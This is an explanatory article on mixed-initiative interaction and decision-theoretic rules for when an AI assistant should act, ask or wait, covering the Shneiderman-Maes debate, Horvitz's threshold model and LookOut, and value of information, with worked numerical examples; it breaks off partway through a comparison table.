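# When an AI assistant should act, ask or wait: mixed-initiative interaction and decision-theoretic models of asking

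## What is mixed-initiative interaction?

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the computer system may take the next step, and each can hand the lead to the other. For example, a person who uses a scheduling assistant might receive an email proposing a meeting about the budget on Thursday at three. The assistant can find the date in the text, open the calendar and fill in an appointment, but it cannot be certain that the person wants that. It can create the appointment on its best guess, ask, or leave the person alone.

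Acting, asking and waiting can each be the wrong choice, with different consequences. If the assistant creates an unwanted appointment, the person has to notice the entry and delete it. If the assistant also sent an acceptance, a colleague is now planning around a meeting the person never agreed to. A question about a message the person meant to ignore takes attention away from other work. Even a welcome question takes some effort to answer, and the assistant could have made the appointment without it. If the assistant does nothing when the person wanted help, the person has to find the day and type in the details by hand, or forgets and misses the meeting.

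An agent's ask-or-act policy is the rule it uses to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing in each situation. Two research traditions have worked on such rules. One grew out of dialogue and interface design and uses the term mixed initiative. The other studies adjustable autonomy, an agent's ability to change, while running, which decisions it makes itself and which it passes to others. The best-documented deployment of adjustable autonomy is the Electric Elves, a set of office agents from 2000. The traditions overlap heavily and differ mostly in whether they start from a conversation or from an agent already working unattended.

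### Where the term came from

A participant in a conversation can have the turn without having the initiative. Chess and Go players make the same distinction. When a player's move merely answers a threat, that player has the turn but the opponent has the initiative. Similarly, a pupil who answers a teacher's question leaves the initiative with the teacher, unless the pupil replies with a question of their own.

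The term comes from computer tutoring. Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace its first known use to 1970, the year of Jaime Carbonell's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. Carbonell's program stored the subject matter as a network of facts and generated its questions and their answers from that network. It could therefore also answer the student's own questions, and either side could steer the dialogue. Another tutoring system of the 1970s taught secretaries to use a text editor. Its designers made mixed initiative one of their two founding principles so that beginners would not feel trapped in the lesson.

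By the end of the 1990s, the term had spread well beyond tutoring. The introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of three essays from 1999, defines it as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. Its example is AIDE, a program that helps a user explore a dataset by suggesting analyses and following the user's directions about what to do next. Jiang and Arkin found no consensus on a definition, and they note that the most prominent ones all come from human-computer interaction. Definitions differ partly because "initiative" can mean steering a conversation, setting a goal or simply doing the next thing. The last sense is the relevant one for the scheduling assistant.

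### Agents or direct manipulation

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated who should act next at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects and changes them in quick, reversible steps, with the screen responding in about a tenth of a second. The argument for it is that users who can see what is there can predict what their actions will do, which gives them control and lets them take responsibility for the result. By this argument, software that acts on its own initiative undermines both control and responsibility, because users can't predict what it will do.

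Shneiderman plotted 4,700 young offenders' cases by age and by the number of days until a treatment decision, to show what people can do with a good display. Some odd lines on the screen looked like a bug but turned out to be drug arrests from one county, all brought in on the same day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone would have programmed an agent to look for them. The example supports good displays but is a weak argument against agents, as a member of the audience pointed out, because both sides wanted good displays and the debate needed cases where agents did harm. Shneiderman's remarks on cockpits and reactor control rooms are closer to such cases. Operators who cannot predict an automatic system switch it off, and in an emergency they may switch off something that would have helped.

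Maes used "agent" to mean a program that knows one person's habits and interests, adapts as they change, keeps running while the person does something else, and takes initiative. Maes argued that people needed such programs because they were overloaded. The web was too large and disorderly to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and people had more and more things to keep track of. Overloaded people delegate tasks, even ones with good interfaces. Maes, for example, would not repair a car engine even if it had a perfect interface for the job.

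Kasbah, one of the Media Laboratory's agents, let sellers delegate haggling while setting the limits themselves. For example, someone selling a used CD could tell it to ask for $12, to go no lower than $9, and to hold the price until near the end of two months.

The two agreed more than the title suggests. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and insisted that users must understand an agent and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that adaptive methods could be useful out of sight, as in a car engine that adjusts itself, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes also observed that they had been working on different problems. Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with orderly data, while hers were untrained people on the web, where a bad recommendation hardly matters.

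The remark about the harm errors do deserved more attention than it got. An agent may as well guess when a wrong guess does almost no harm, but few people would want it to guess when a mistake would be disastrous. Most office work lies between these extremes, where errors do some harm but leaving all the work to the person has drawbacks too. Neither debater offered a way to decide whether the agent should step in for a particular message at a particular time.

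Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research took up that problem two years later. His essay *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* proposed combining direct control and automation instead of choosing between them. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, also from 1999, he blamed the failures of interface agents on poor guesses about what users want, poor timing, too little thought about the costs and benefits of acting, and too few chances for the user to guide or correct the result. He also warned against using clever reasoning to make up for a bad interface.

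Several of the paper's twelve principles seem to combine Shneiderman's and Maes's positions. Users should be able to start or dismiss the service directly, as Shneiderman wanted, and the system should infer what they want and offer help unprompted, as Maes wanted. Other principles come from neither position. An agent should ask when the answer would resolve an important uncertainty, taking into account the bother to the user, and when unsure it should do less but do it correctly. Horvitz tried the principles out in LookOut, an email and calendar program. Mutlu still teaches the 1999 paper, in a 2026 university course on interaction design, as the foundational framework for software that acts unprompted.

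### Levels of automation and single decisions

Engineers had been dividing work between people and machines for much longer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. They also introduced the field's best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels. In the version later researchers usually cite, the human does everything at level one. At level five the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At level ten the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

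Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that a single number is too coarse a measure of automation, because a system can automate gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each to a different degree. A scheduling assistant might read every email without supervision but leave every calendar entry to the user.

Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, points out that designers have traditionally fixed the type and level of automation in advance. Adaptable automation instead lets the operator change the level at any time, as a pilot can with some autopilots. Adaptive automation lets the system change the level, which raises a question of authority, since a common principle in the field is that the human should have the final say.

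A fixed level doesn't suit the scheduling assistant well. At level five it would ask about every message, even when the answer is obvious. At a level where it acts first and reports afterwards, it would create an appointment for every message that mentions a day. A case-by-case policy could create an appointment for one message, ask about another and ignore a third. The scale is still useful because it describes the options the policy chooses from.

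This flexibility makes the assistant less predictable, which is the drawback Shneiderman named. Users can't rely on being asked, as they could if the assistant always asked, and have to learn when its calculation will favor asking.

In its undersea research, Sheridan's laboratory at MIT distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on the same task at once, from trading it, where one takes over from the other. In one example, an operator starts a stored program, the mechanical arm unscrews a nut, and control returns to the operator as soon as the nut comes free. The operator can also take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Researchers on adjustable autonomy call passing the right to make one decision from an agent to a person, or back, a transfer of control.

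Discussions of levels tend to blur how capable the agent is, how much it is allowed to do, and who should decide the matter at hand. Capability depends on the agent and the task, such as how often it reads the date in an email correctly. The owner or the designer sets permission, usually in advance, as with Kasbah's $9 floor. Who should decide depends on the particular case.

Whether an assistant can do a task, whether it is allowed to, and whether it should do so without asking can have different answers. An assistant may read dates perfectly and have full permission to edit the calendar, but should perhaps still ask before adding an interview with a rival firm where the owner's colleagues can see it. Making it better at reading dates would not help, because the missing information is about what the owner wants. Conversely, a mediocre agent may do well to decide alone when nobody can reach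 the owner and a late answer is worse than an imperfect one. Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues (2009) made a related distinction for calendar agents in *Mixed-Initiative Negotiation*, arguing that these agents must understand when autonomous action is "possible, preferred, or expedient".

### Belief, utility and expected utility

Deciding a single case means weighing uncertainty against downsides. Horvitz took the method from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and it requires a probability and a set of utilities.

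The probability here is a degree of belief. A shopper on the way home who can't remember whether there is any milk left might give a probability of 0.4 to having run out. The milk has either run out or it hasn't, so the number describes the shopper's information rather than anything random about the fridge. Betting is one way to make the number precise. A shopper with this belief would think 40 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the milk has run out. Someone at home who has just opened the fridge would give a different number, even if neither has made a mistake.

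Utility measures how good an outcome is for a person, here on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The shopper's best outcome is to go straight home and find milk there, and the worst is to go straight home and find none. Buying milk that turns out to be needed might rate 0.9, since it involves a stop at the shop, and buying milk that turns out to be unnecessary might rate 0.6. A rating of 0.6 means the shopper would be indifferent between getting the unnecessary carton for certain and taking a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst.

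Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed:

- Buying milk: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72
- Going straight home: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

So the shopper should buy milk even though there is probably some at home, because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. The choice of scale doesn't matter, since doubling all four utilities or adding the same amount to each would still leave buying ahead.

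The assistant's problem has the same shape. Write G for the person's goal of having the appointment made, and p for the goal probability, the agent's probability that the person has that goal, given what it has observed. Let A stand for acting and N for doing nothing, and let u(A, G) be the utility of acting when the person wants the service and u(A, not G) the utility of acting when the person does not. Then:

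- Expected utility of acting = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)
- Expected utility of doing nothing = p × u(N, G) + (1 − p) × u(N, not G)

Horvitz holds that an agent should act on its own only when acting has the higher expected value for the user. However, designers can choose whose utilities to count, and that choice matters for a calendar agent. As Berry and colleagues point out, an agent that manages someone's time also deals with other people who share or depend on the same commitments. If it mistakenly accepts a meeting, it also inconveniences the colleague who emailed the request, which a calculation based only on the owner's convenience leaves out.

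## When should an assistant act, ask or do nothing?

The formulas for acting and doing nothing need ratings for four outcomes, and the rest of Horvitz's 1999 model follows from those ratings. His paper has graphs but no worked numbers, so here are some invented ones for the scheduling assistant:

| | Person wants the appointment (G) | Person does not want it (not G) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant creates it (A) | 1 | 0 |
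| Assistant does nothing (N) | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The best outcome is when the assistant schedules an appointment the user wants, and the worst is when it schedules one the user doesn't want. If the user wants an appointment but has to type it in by hand, the outcome rates 0.3. If there is nothing to schedule and the assistant leaves the user alone, it rates 0.8.

### The threshold between acting and doing nothing

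Putting these ratings into the two expected-utility formulas gives:

- Expected utility of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Expected utility of doing nothing = p × 0.3 + (1 − p) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 0.5p

Both are straight lines when plotted against p. At the left edge of the graph, where p is 0 and the person certainly does not want the appointment, each line starts at its rating in the right-hand column of the table. At the right edge, where p is 1, each line ends at its rating in the left-hand column. The line for acting rises from 0 to 1, while the line for doing nothing falls from 0.8 to 0.3. At any p, the assistant should choose the option whose line is higher.

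The lines cross at the threshold probability, which Horvitz calls p*. Here p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.8 and p* is about 0.53. The assistant should ignore a message when p is 0.5 and create an appointment when p is 0.6.

Horvitz says only that one can find p* by setting the two expected utilities equal. The algebra is short:

p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G) = p × u(N, G) + (1 − p) × u(N, not G)

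Moving the terms with p to one side and those with 1 − p to the other gives:

p × [u(A, G) − u(N, G)] = (1 − p) × [u(N, not G) − u(A, not G)]

The left bracket is the benefit of acting for a person who wants the service. The right bracket is the harm of acting for a person who does not. Solving for p:

p* = harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

In the example, the benefit is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the harm is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so the threshold is again 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. It is 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.9 if an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good.

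The designer only has to judge, for each kind of person, how much worse the wrong response is than the right one. The formula subtracts ratings only within a column, so adding 0.2 to both numbers in the right-hand column would not change the result. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide whether being left alone with an irrelevant email is better or worse than having to type in a wanted appointment.

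Doctors had the same rule two decades earlier. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a version in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by H gives the formula above.

### Asking as a third line

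Horvitz then adds a third option, asking the person, with two ratings of its own. Suppose u(Q, G) is 0.85 and u(Q, not G) is 0.6. A person who wants the appointment answers yes and gets it, but has lost a little to the interruption, so the outcome rates 0.85 instead of 1. A person who does not want it answers no and goes back to reading, at 0.6 instead of 0.8. The expected utility of asking is then:

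0.85p + 0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.25p

This line is flatter than the other two and lies between them at both edges of the graph. Asking is never the best response when the assistant is certain, and never the worst. Its advantage appears in the middle:

| p | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 0.8 − 0.5p = 0.6 + 0.25p, which gives p = 0.2 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.27. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.6 + 0.25p = p, which gives p = 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. The assistant should do nothing when p is below about 0.27, ask when p is between 0.27 and 0.80, and act when p is higher.

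The old threshold of 0.53 no longer matters, because it lies inside the range where asking is best. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) showed that this is true whenever there is a range where the middle option is best. For messages between 0.53 and 0.80, the assistant used to make an appointment without asking, and for messages between 0.27 and 0.53 it did nothing. Now it asks about all of them. So an assistant that can ask will act on its own less often, but it will also interrupt people about messages it would otherwise have ignored.

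Medicine again had a similar model earlier. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived one threshold between withholding treatment and ordering a test, and another between testing and treating straight away. They calculated both from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Horvitz's model has no separate term for the reliability of the person's answer, so it has to be included in the two ratings for asking.

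### When no probability justifies a question

A question can be more of a nuisance, for example if it appears in a dialog box that blocks the screen and takes several clicks to answer. If u(Q, G) is 0.6 and u(Q, not G) is 0.3, the expected utility of asking is 0.3 + 0.3p. Asking then beats doing nothing only when p is above 0.625, and it beats acting only when p is below 0.43. No probability meets both conditions, so the assistant should never ask, even when it has almost no idea what the person wants. It should again act when p is above 0.53 and do nothing when p is below it.

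To see whether asking is ever worthwhile, we only need to check p*, the point where asking compares best with acting and doing nothing. In the first example, asking is worth 0.73 at p*, while acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.53. In the second, asking is worth only 0.46.

The check gives a general condition. Acting is right for the person who wants the service, and doing nothing is right for the person who does not. Asking falls short of the right response by some amount in each case, and these two shortfalls are the cost of asking. At p*, acting falls short by (benefit × harm) ÷ (benefit + harm) on average. Working out the same average for asking and requiring it to be smaller gives:

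(cost of asking someone who wants the service ÷ benefit) + (cost of asking someone who does not ÷ harm) < 1

In the first example, the sum is 0.15 ÷ 0.7 + 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.46, so there is a range in which asking is best. In the second, it is 0.4 ÷ 0.7 + 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.20, so there is no such range. It follows that a question is never worth asking if it does at least half as much harm as each of the two mistakes it could prevent. The condition assumes that both mistakes do some harm and that asking always does some too.

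The range of probabilities in which asking is worthwhile depends heavily on the stakes. Liu and colleagues worked through an oil company's choice between investing in a field, leaving it alone and paying for further analysis. For one type of field, the analysis is worthwhile when the probability of oil is between 0.17 and 0.40. For another, the range is only 0.615 to 0.647, so the company should nearly always decide at once.

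At the other extreme is a robot that might injure someone. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a decision rule for robots that take spoken or written instructions through a language model. For an unsafe instruction, the rule assigns a penalty of 20 to executing it, 2 to asking about it and 0 to refusing it. For a perfectly clear instruction, the penalties are 0 for executing, 1 for asking and 4 for refusing. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or unsafe, then by the same algebra the robot should refuse when the probability that it is clear is below 0.40, execute when it is above about 0.95, and ask in between.

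### How circumstances move the thresholds

The ratings, and therefore the thresholds, depend on the situation. Horvitz gives three examples. An unwanted action is worse when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting. It is less bad on a larger screen, where a needless calendar window covers less of what the user is looking at, so the threshold is lower. The threshold is also lower when the user is rushed, because getting no help is then worse.

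He describes these shifts for the choice between acting and doing nothing. Once the assistant can ask as well, a change in one rating may move only one of the two thresholds. The table changes the running example one circumstance at a time, again with invented numbers:

| Situation | Changed ratings | p* without asking | Do nothing below | Act above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | none | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
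| Larger screen | u(A, not G) = 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Rushed user | u(N, G) = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| User deep in other work | u(A, not G) = −0.4, u(Q, not G) = 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Service one click away | u(N, G) = 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

(The negative rating is harmless, since the zero of the scale was an arbitrary choice.)

The larger screen affects only the choice between asking and acting. With a rushed user, the assistant should act more readily if it can't ask, but if it can, the threshold for acting stays at 0.80 and the assistant only asks more readily. That seems wrong for someone in a hurry, and it happens because the row doesn't change the ratings for asking. If the delay also lowers u(Q, G) from 0.85 to 0.75, the threshold for acting falls to about 0.71. Horvitz's discussion of context covers the ratings for acting and doing nothing, but the ratings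 for asking change with the situation too.

The last row shows the effect of Horvitz's principle of direct control. If a person can get the appointment with one click, silence does little harm even when they wanted help, so the assistant should keep quiet up to a 0.57 probability that they want it. Good direct controls make unprompted help less necessary, which supports Shneiderman's position without relying on arguments about control or responsibility.

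Other principles also change the ratings. Horvitz asks designers to minimize the harm from poor guesses, for example with offers that time out and simple gestures for rejecting them. This raises u(A, not G) and u(Q, not G), so the assistant can take more initiative. His principles on uncertainty about the user's goals, on weighing benefits against drawbacks, and on dialog to resolve key uncertainties describe the model itself. Those on courteous behavior and on remembering recent exchanges mostly concern how the assistant behaves after it has chosen.

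### LookOut, the model in a working program

Horvitz's test bed, LookOut, worked on top of Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule something. It used a support vector machine, a text classifier that learns a weight for each textual feature and adds up the weights, and converted the result into a probability. Horvitz initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

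A companion patent, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action* (Horvitz, 2003), explains in more detail what went into that probability. Phrases such as "let's meet" count as evidence, and so does information outside the text. A message addressed only to the user is more likely to lead to an appointment than one sent to a large group, as is a meeting notice from the user's manager compared with one from someone else. "Good luck, Bob, on your new venture" should score low, while "How about lunch on Thursday?" should score high enough for the program to add lunch with the sender to the calendar for Thursday at noon.

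LookOut then compared the probability with its two thresholds. Below the lower one it did nothing, though the user could still click an icon to start the service. Between the thresholds it asked, either in a dialog box or through an animated character that spoke the question and listened for an answer such as "sure" or "go away". Above the upper threshold it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The user could edit the entry before saving it, so an unwanted action did little harm. LookOut also held back its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

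Users could rate the outcomes and let LookOut compute the thresholds, or set the two thresholds directly. With the patent's example thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, LookOut would ask about a message at 0.6. The patent suggests that a wary user might set the upper threshold above 0.9, while one who had come to trust the program might choose 0.7.

Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly assuming some set of utilities. The wary user's threshold implies a ratio between two quantities. The first is the extra harm of an unwanted appointment over an unwanted question, and the second is the bother of a question to someone who would have been happy for LookOut to go ahead. The ratio is nine at a threshold of 90 percent, four at the example's 80 percent, and a little over two at 70 percent.

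*The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an earlier Microsoft assistant with a simpler control. This prototype for Excel inferred what help a user needed and used a single probability threshold, set by the user, to decide when to offer it. The Office Assistant descended from that prototype.

When LookOut could not pin down a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. This follows the principle of doing less when unsure, and the threshold reasoning applies here too. Suppose an appointment at the right hour rates 1, one at the wrong hour 0.4 and a view of the right week 0.7. The assistant should then guess the hour only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Being able to do part of the job gives an assistant an alternative to making a risky guess or asking a question, one that does little harm when the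 guess is poor and doesn't require the user to answer.

Horvitz's paper describes the design of LookOut and reports timing data from several users on how long people read a message before they are ready to schedule. It reports no controlled test of whether the policy helped, either by comparing users with and without LookOut or by comparing the two-threshold policy with a simpler one, such as always asking. The thresholds follow from the ratings by arithmetic, but it would take an experiment to find out whether real users have stable ratings of this kind and whether a program can estimate them.

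### What the model takes for granted

The model considers a single goal. A real message might call for an appointment, a reply, a reminder or a polite refusal, and some mistakes are worse than others. The agent then needs a probability for each possibility, and one number is no longer enough to decide. Derner's robot, for instance, distinguishes instructions that are clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. It executes an instruction only if the probability that it is clear exceeds the sum of 5 times the probability that it is ambiguous, 2 times the probability that it is impossible and 18 times the probability that it is unsafe. If an instruction is 90 percent likely to be clear and 10 percent likely to be ambiguous, the robot executes it, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. If it is 90 percent likely to be clear and 10 percent likely to be unsafe, the robot asks, because 0.9 is less than 1.8.

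Derner also tested this extended rule, though only on written instructions, without people or physical robots. He used three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step, and scored every decision by its cost. On household instructions, the rule's average cost was 0.28 per decision, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 when the same models decided without the rule, including when the prompt listed the costs. The rule executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two other sets of tests, it had significantly lower costs in about half the comparisons and never significantly higher ones. Some of the advantage comes from the setup, since Derner fitted the rule to 432 labeled instructions that the prompted models never saw, and he settled on the candidate versions of the rule after seeing test results. The results are still decent evidence that explicit thresholds can work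 better than a model's own judgment about when to ask, at least when everyone agrees on the costs.

A second simplification is that the model treats each decision separately. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes the problem this caused for Gumbo, an assistant that watches a user's screen and suggests things it could do. Gumbo's developers reused Horvitz's calculation, and too many suggestions passed its test. Each was worth showing by itself, but the tenth suggestion in a few minutes is more annoying than the first, and the model gives both the same penalty. The developers added a limit of one suggestion per minute. This prevents the excess, but the model still doesn't calculate how much each further interruption bothers the user.

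Treating decisions separately also hides a reason to ask, which is that the answer can improve later decisions. *Vision* (2026), a paper about future assistants that track their own uncertainty, argues that two predictions with the same probability may deserve different treatment. One may rest on a long record of this person's choices and the other on what people in general do. The difference is irrelevant for a single email, because the expected utilities depend only on p, but it can matter a good deal over a series of emails. The assistant can use a new user's answer to decide how to treat many later messages, whereas it learns almost nothing from a familiar user's hundredth answer. Horvitz's model counts only the benefit for the current message, so an assistant that follows it asks new users too little. LookOut did learn from its users, but by saving messages as examples according to whether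 the user then opened the calendar, which takes less effort from users than answering questions.

The threshold can also depend on the message itself. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the medical version works only if the ratings of the outcomes do not depend on the probability. In email, the two are likely to change together. A note from the manager makes it more likely that the user wants an appointment, and it also makes missing that appointment worse. The assistant can account for this by rating the outcomes separately for each message, but not by using a fixed pair of thresholds, such as the ones LookOut's users could set.

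All of this assumes that the utilities are known. Measuring one exactly means asking the person to compare an outcome with a gamble, as in the milk example. Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, call such questions "practically impossible to answer with confidence". People also misjudge what they will like in software they have never used. Hui and Boutilier therefore had 8 people format text in PowerPoint with help of varying quality before stating a preference, while 13 others answered hypothetical questions. They found that hands-on experience helped people understand uncertain outcomes, but it was slow because a single comparison took 20 formatting tasks.

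Gumbo's developers call the missing costs and benefits "a major cold start hurdle" for such systems. They had a language model estimate them from what the assistant had already inferred about the user. The assistant can then do the calculation from the first day, but an error in the estimates shifts the thresholds just as a real change in the user's preferences would.

The model also leaves out permission. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that act unprompted, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) separate the record of what the user has authorized from the assistant's beliefs about the user, and let only verified consent change that record. In Horvitz's terms, the agent should compare only the options it is allowed to take. If an assistant is 95 percent sure the user would like it to accept an invitation but has no permission to send email, it should ask or prepare a draft.

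Finally, the ratings for asking assume that the person replies and that the reply settles the matter, but people click "yes" without reading. If the answer is wrong one time in ten, whichever answer is correct, and the assistant follows it, u(Q, G) in the running example falls from 0.85 to 0.78 and u(Q, not G) from 0.6 to 0.52. The range in which the assistant should ask shrinks from 0.27–0.80 to about 0.37–0.70. Derner similarly gives a higher penalty to asking about an unsafe instruction than to asking about a clear one, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out.

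The user may also not answer. In that case LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That is reasonable when the only result is an email without a calendar entry. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), a study of agents that hand decisions to people, points out that Horvitz's calculation has no term for a late reply. When delay does harm, as when colleagues are waiting to hear whether a meeting will happen, the best choice depends on how fast the harm grows as well as on p.

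## What is the answer to a question worth?

In the threshold model, each rating for asking combines how much the answer improves the assistant's choice with how much the question bothers the person. The designer only has to judge the bother, because the improvement can be calculated from the ratings for acting and doing nothing.

In decision theory, the value of information is how much the expected result improves because the agent can choose after hearing an answer, before subtracting the cost of asking. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) traces the idea to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on decision analysis and, in statistics, to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on designing experiments. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) brought utilities and degrees of belief to the economics of sampling, where the question is whether more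 data would be worth its cost.

To calculate what an answer is worth, the agent finds the option that would be best after each possible answer, along with that option's expected utility. It averages these utilities, weighting each by how likely it thinks that answer is. It then subtracts the expected utility of the option that is best given what it knows now.

In the first example at p = 0.5, acting is worth 0.5 and doing nothing 0.55, so without an answer the assistant should do nothing. If it asks whether the person wants the appointment and can rely on the reply, it expects a yes half the time and a no the other half. It would create the appointment after a yes, which rates 1, and leave the person alone after a no, which rates 0.8.

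- Expected utility with the answer: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90
- Expected utility without it: 0.55
- Value of information: 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35

Asking lowers utility by 0.15 for a person who wants the appointment and by 0.2 for one who does not, so at p = 0.5 it lowers expected utility by 0.175. Subtracting this from the value of the answer leaves 0.175, so the assistant should ask. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton call this remainder the net value of information in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991). They were writing about medical diagnosis programs such as Pathfinder, which helped pathologists identify diseases of the lymph nodes. Such a program recommends a test only if the value of the result exceeds the cost of getting it.

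The same steps work for any p:

- Expected utility with the answer = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.2p
- Expected cost of asking = 0.15p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 − 0.05p
- Difference = 0.6 + 0.25p

This is the asking line from the threshold model, which is therefore a value-of-information calculation that includes the bother of asking. Keeping the value and the bother separate is more convenient when an assistant has many questions to choose from, because the bother may be about the same for all of them, while the value has to be calculated for each.

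A reliable answer is valuable because it prevents the mistake the assistant might otherwise make. Below the threshold p* of 0.53, the assistant would do nothing, and its only possible mistake is to ignore someone who wanted the appointment. That mistake has probability p and loses 0.7, so the answer is worth 0.7p. Above the threshold, the possible mistake is an unwanted appointment, and the answer is worth 0.8 × (1 − p). The value therefore rises from zero at p = 0 to a peak of about 0.37 at p*, then falls back to zero at p = 1.

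### Why a free answer cannot hurt

Apart from its cost, a question is never a bad bet for an agent that uses the answer rationally. To see why, let B be the agent's best option before it asks. B is still available after any answer, so the best option at that point is at least as good as B by the agent's updated probabilities. Now average over the possible answers. The updated probabilities average out to the present ones, so B's average expected utility is the same as B's expected utility now. The best options after the answers therefore do at least as well, on average, as B does now. With k standing for an answer and a for an option:

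Σₖ P(k) × maxₐ EU(a | k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(k) × EU(a | k) = maxₐ EU(a)

As Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*, the first two expressions differ only in the order of choosing and averaging. An agent that asks can choose separately for each answer, while one that doesn't ask has to make a single choice for all of them. The inequality is strict if at least one possible answer would make the present choice worse than some alternative.

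A graph of the expected utility of the better option, acting or doing nothing, at every p is a V with its lowest point at p*. A reliable answer moves the assistant from p = 0.5 to one of the two edges, where the V's heights are 0.8 and 1. The average result is 0.9, the midpoint of the straight line joining those edges, compared with a height of only 0.55 on the V at p = 0.5. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a general proof. In every decision problem, the expected utility of the best choice is a convex function of the agent's beliefs, and a straight line between two points on a convex curve never falls below the curve.

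Frank Ramsey drew such a diagram in an unpublished two-page note in the 1920s. Janina Hosiasson published a proof in 1931, though philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's short 1967 note.

The picture also covers answers that leave some uncertainty. Suppose p is 0.3 and the assistant could find out whether the sender is a colleague or an outsider, which would move p to 0.5 or 0.1 with equal probability. Both are below 0.53, so the assistant would do nothing either way. The average value after the answer is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.65, the same as doing nothing at 0.3, so the answer is worth nothing even though it would change the assistant's belief considerably.

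Skyrms states that the proof assumes getting the answer does not change the situation. He illustrates how this can fail with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. An assistant's question can also change the situation, for example if someone else takes the meeting slot while the assistant waits for a reply. The proof also assumes the agent is certain that it will update correctly and then pick the best option. An assistant that unknowingly misunderstands replies has no guarantee of doing either.

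The guarantee also holds only on average, according to the agent's own probabilities, so a true answer can mislead in a particular case. For example, if the assistant learns that the sender is the user's manager, it may raise p so much that the assistant creates an appointment the user doesn't want.

### Three rules for asking

Many systems use simpler rules than net value of information. Under a confidence cut-off, the system asks whenever the probability of its best guess is below a fixed number. Under information gain, it asks the question with the largest expected drop in uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. An even chance between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, an even chance among four has 2 bits, and a 90 to 10 split between two has only 0.47 bits.

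Four situations show how the rules differ:

- The assistant is certain that the person wants the appointment but cannot tell which of four equally likely projects it concerns. The calendar entry would be the same for all four.
- The assistant does not know whether the person wants the appointment, and p is 0.5.
- It is 90 percent sure that the person wants a private calendar entry.
- It is 90 percent sure again, but creating the entry also sends an acceptance to a client, and an unwanted acceptance rates −2 instead of 0.

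| Situation | Confidence in best guess | Uncertainty removed | Value of information | Cost of asking | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which project? | 25% | 2 bits | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
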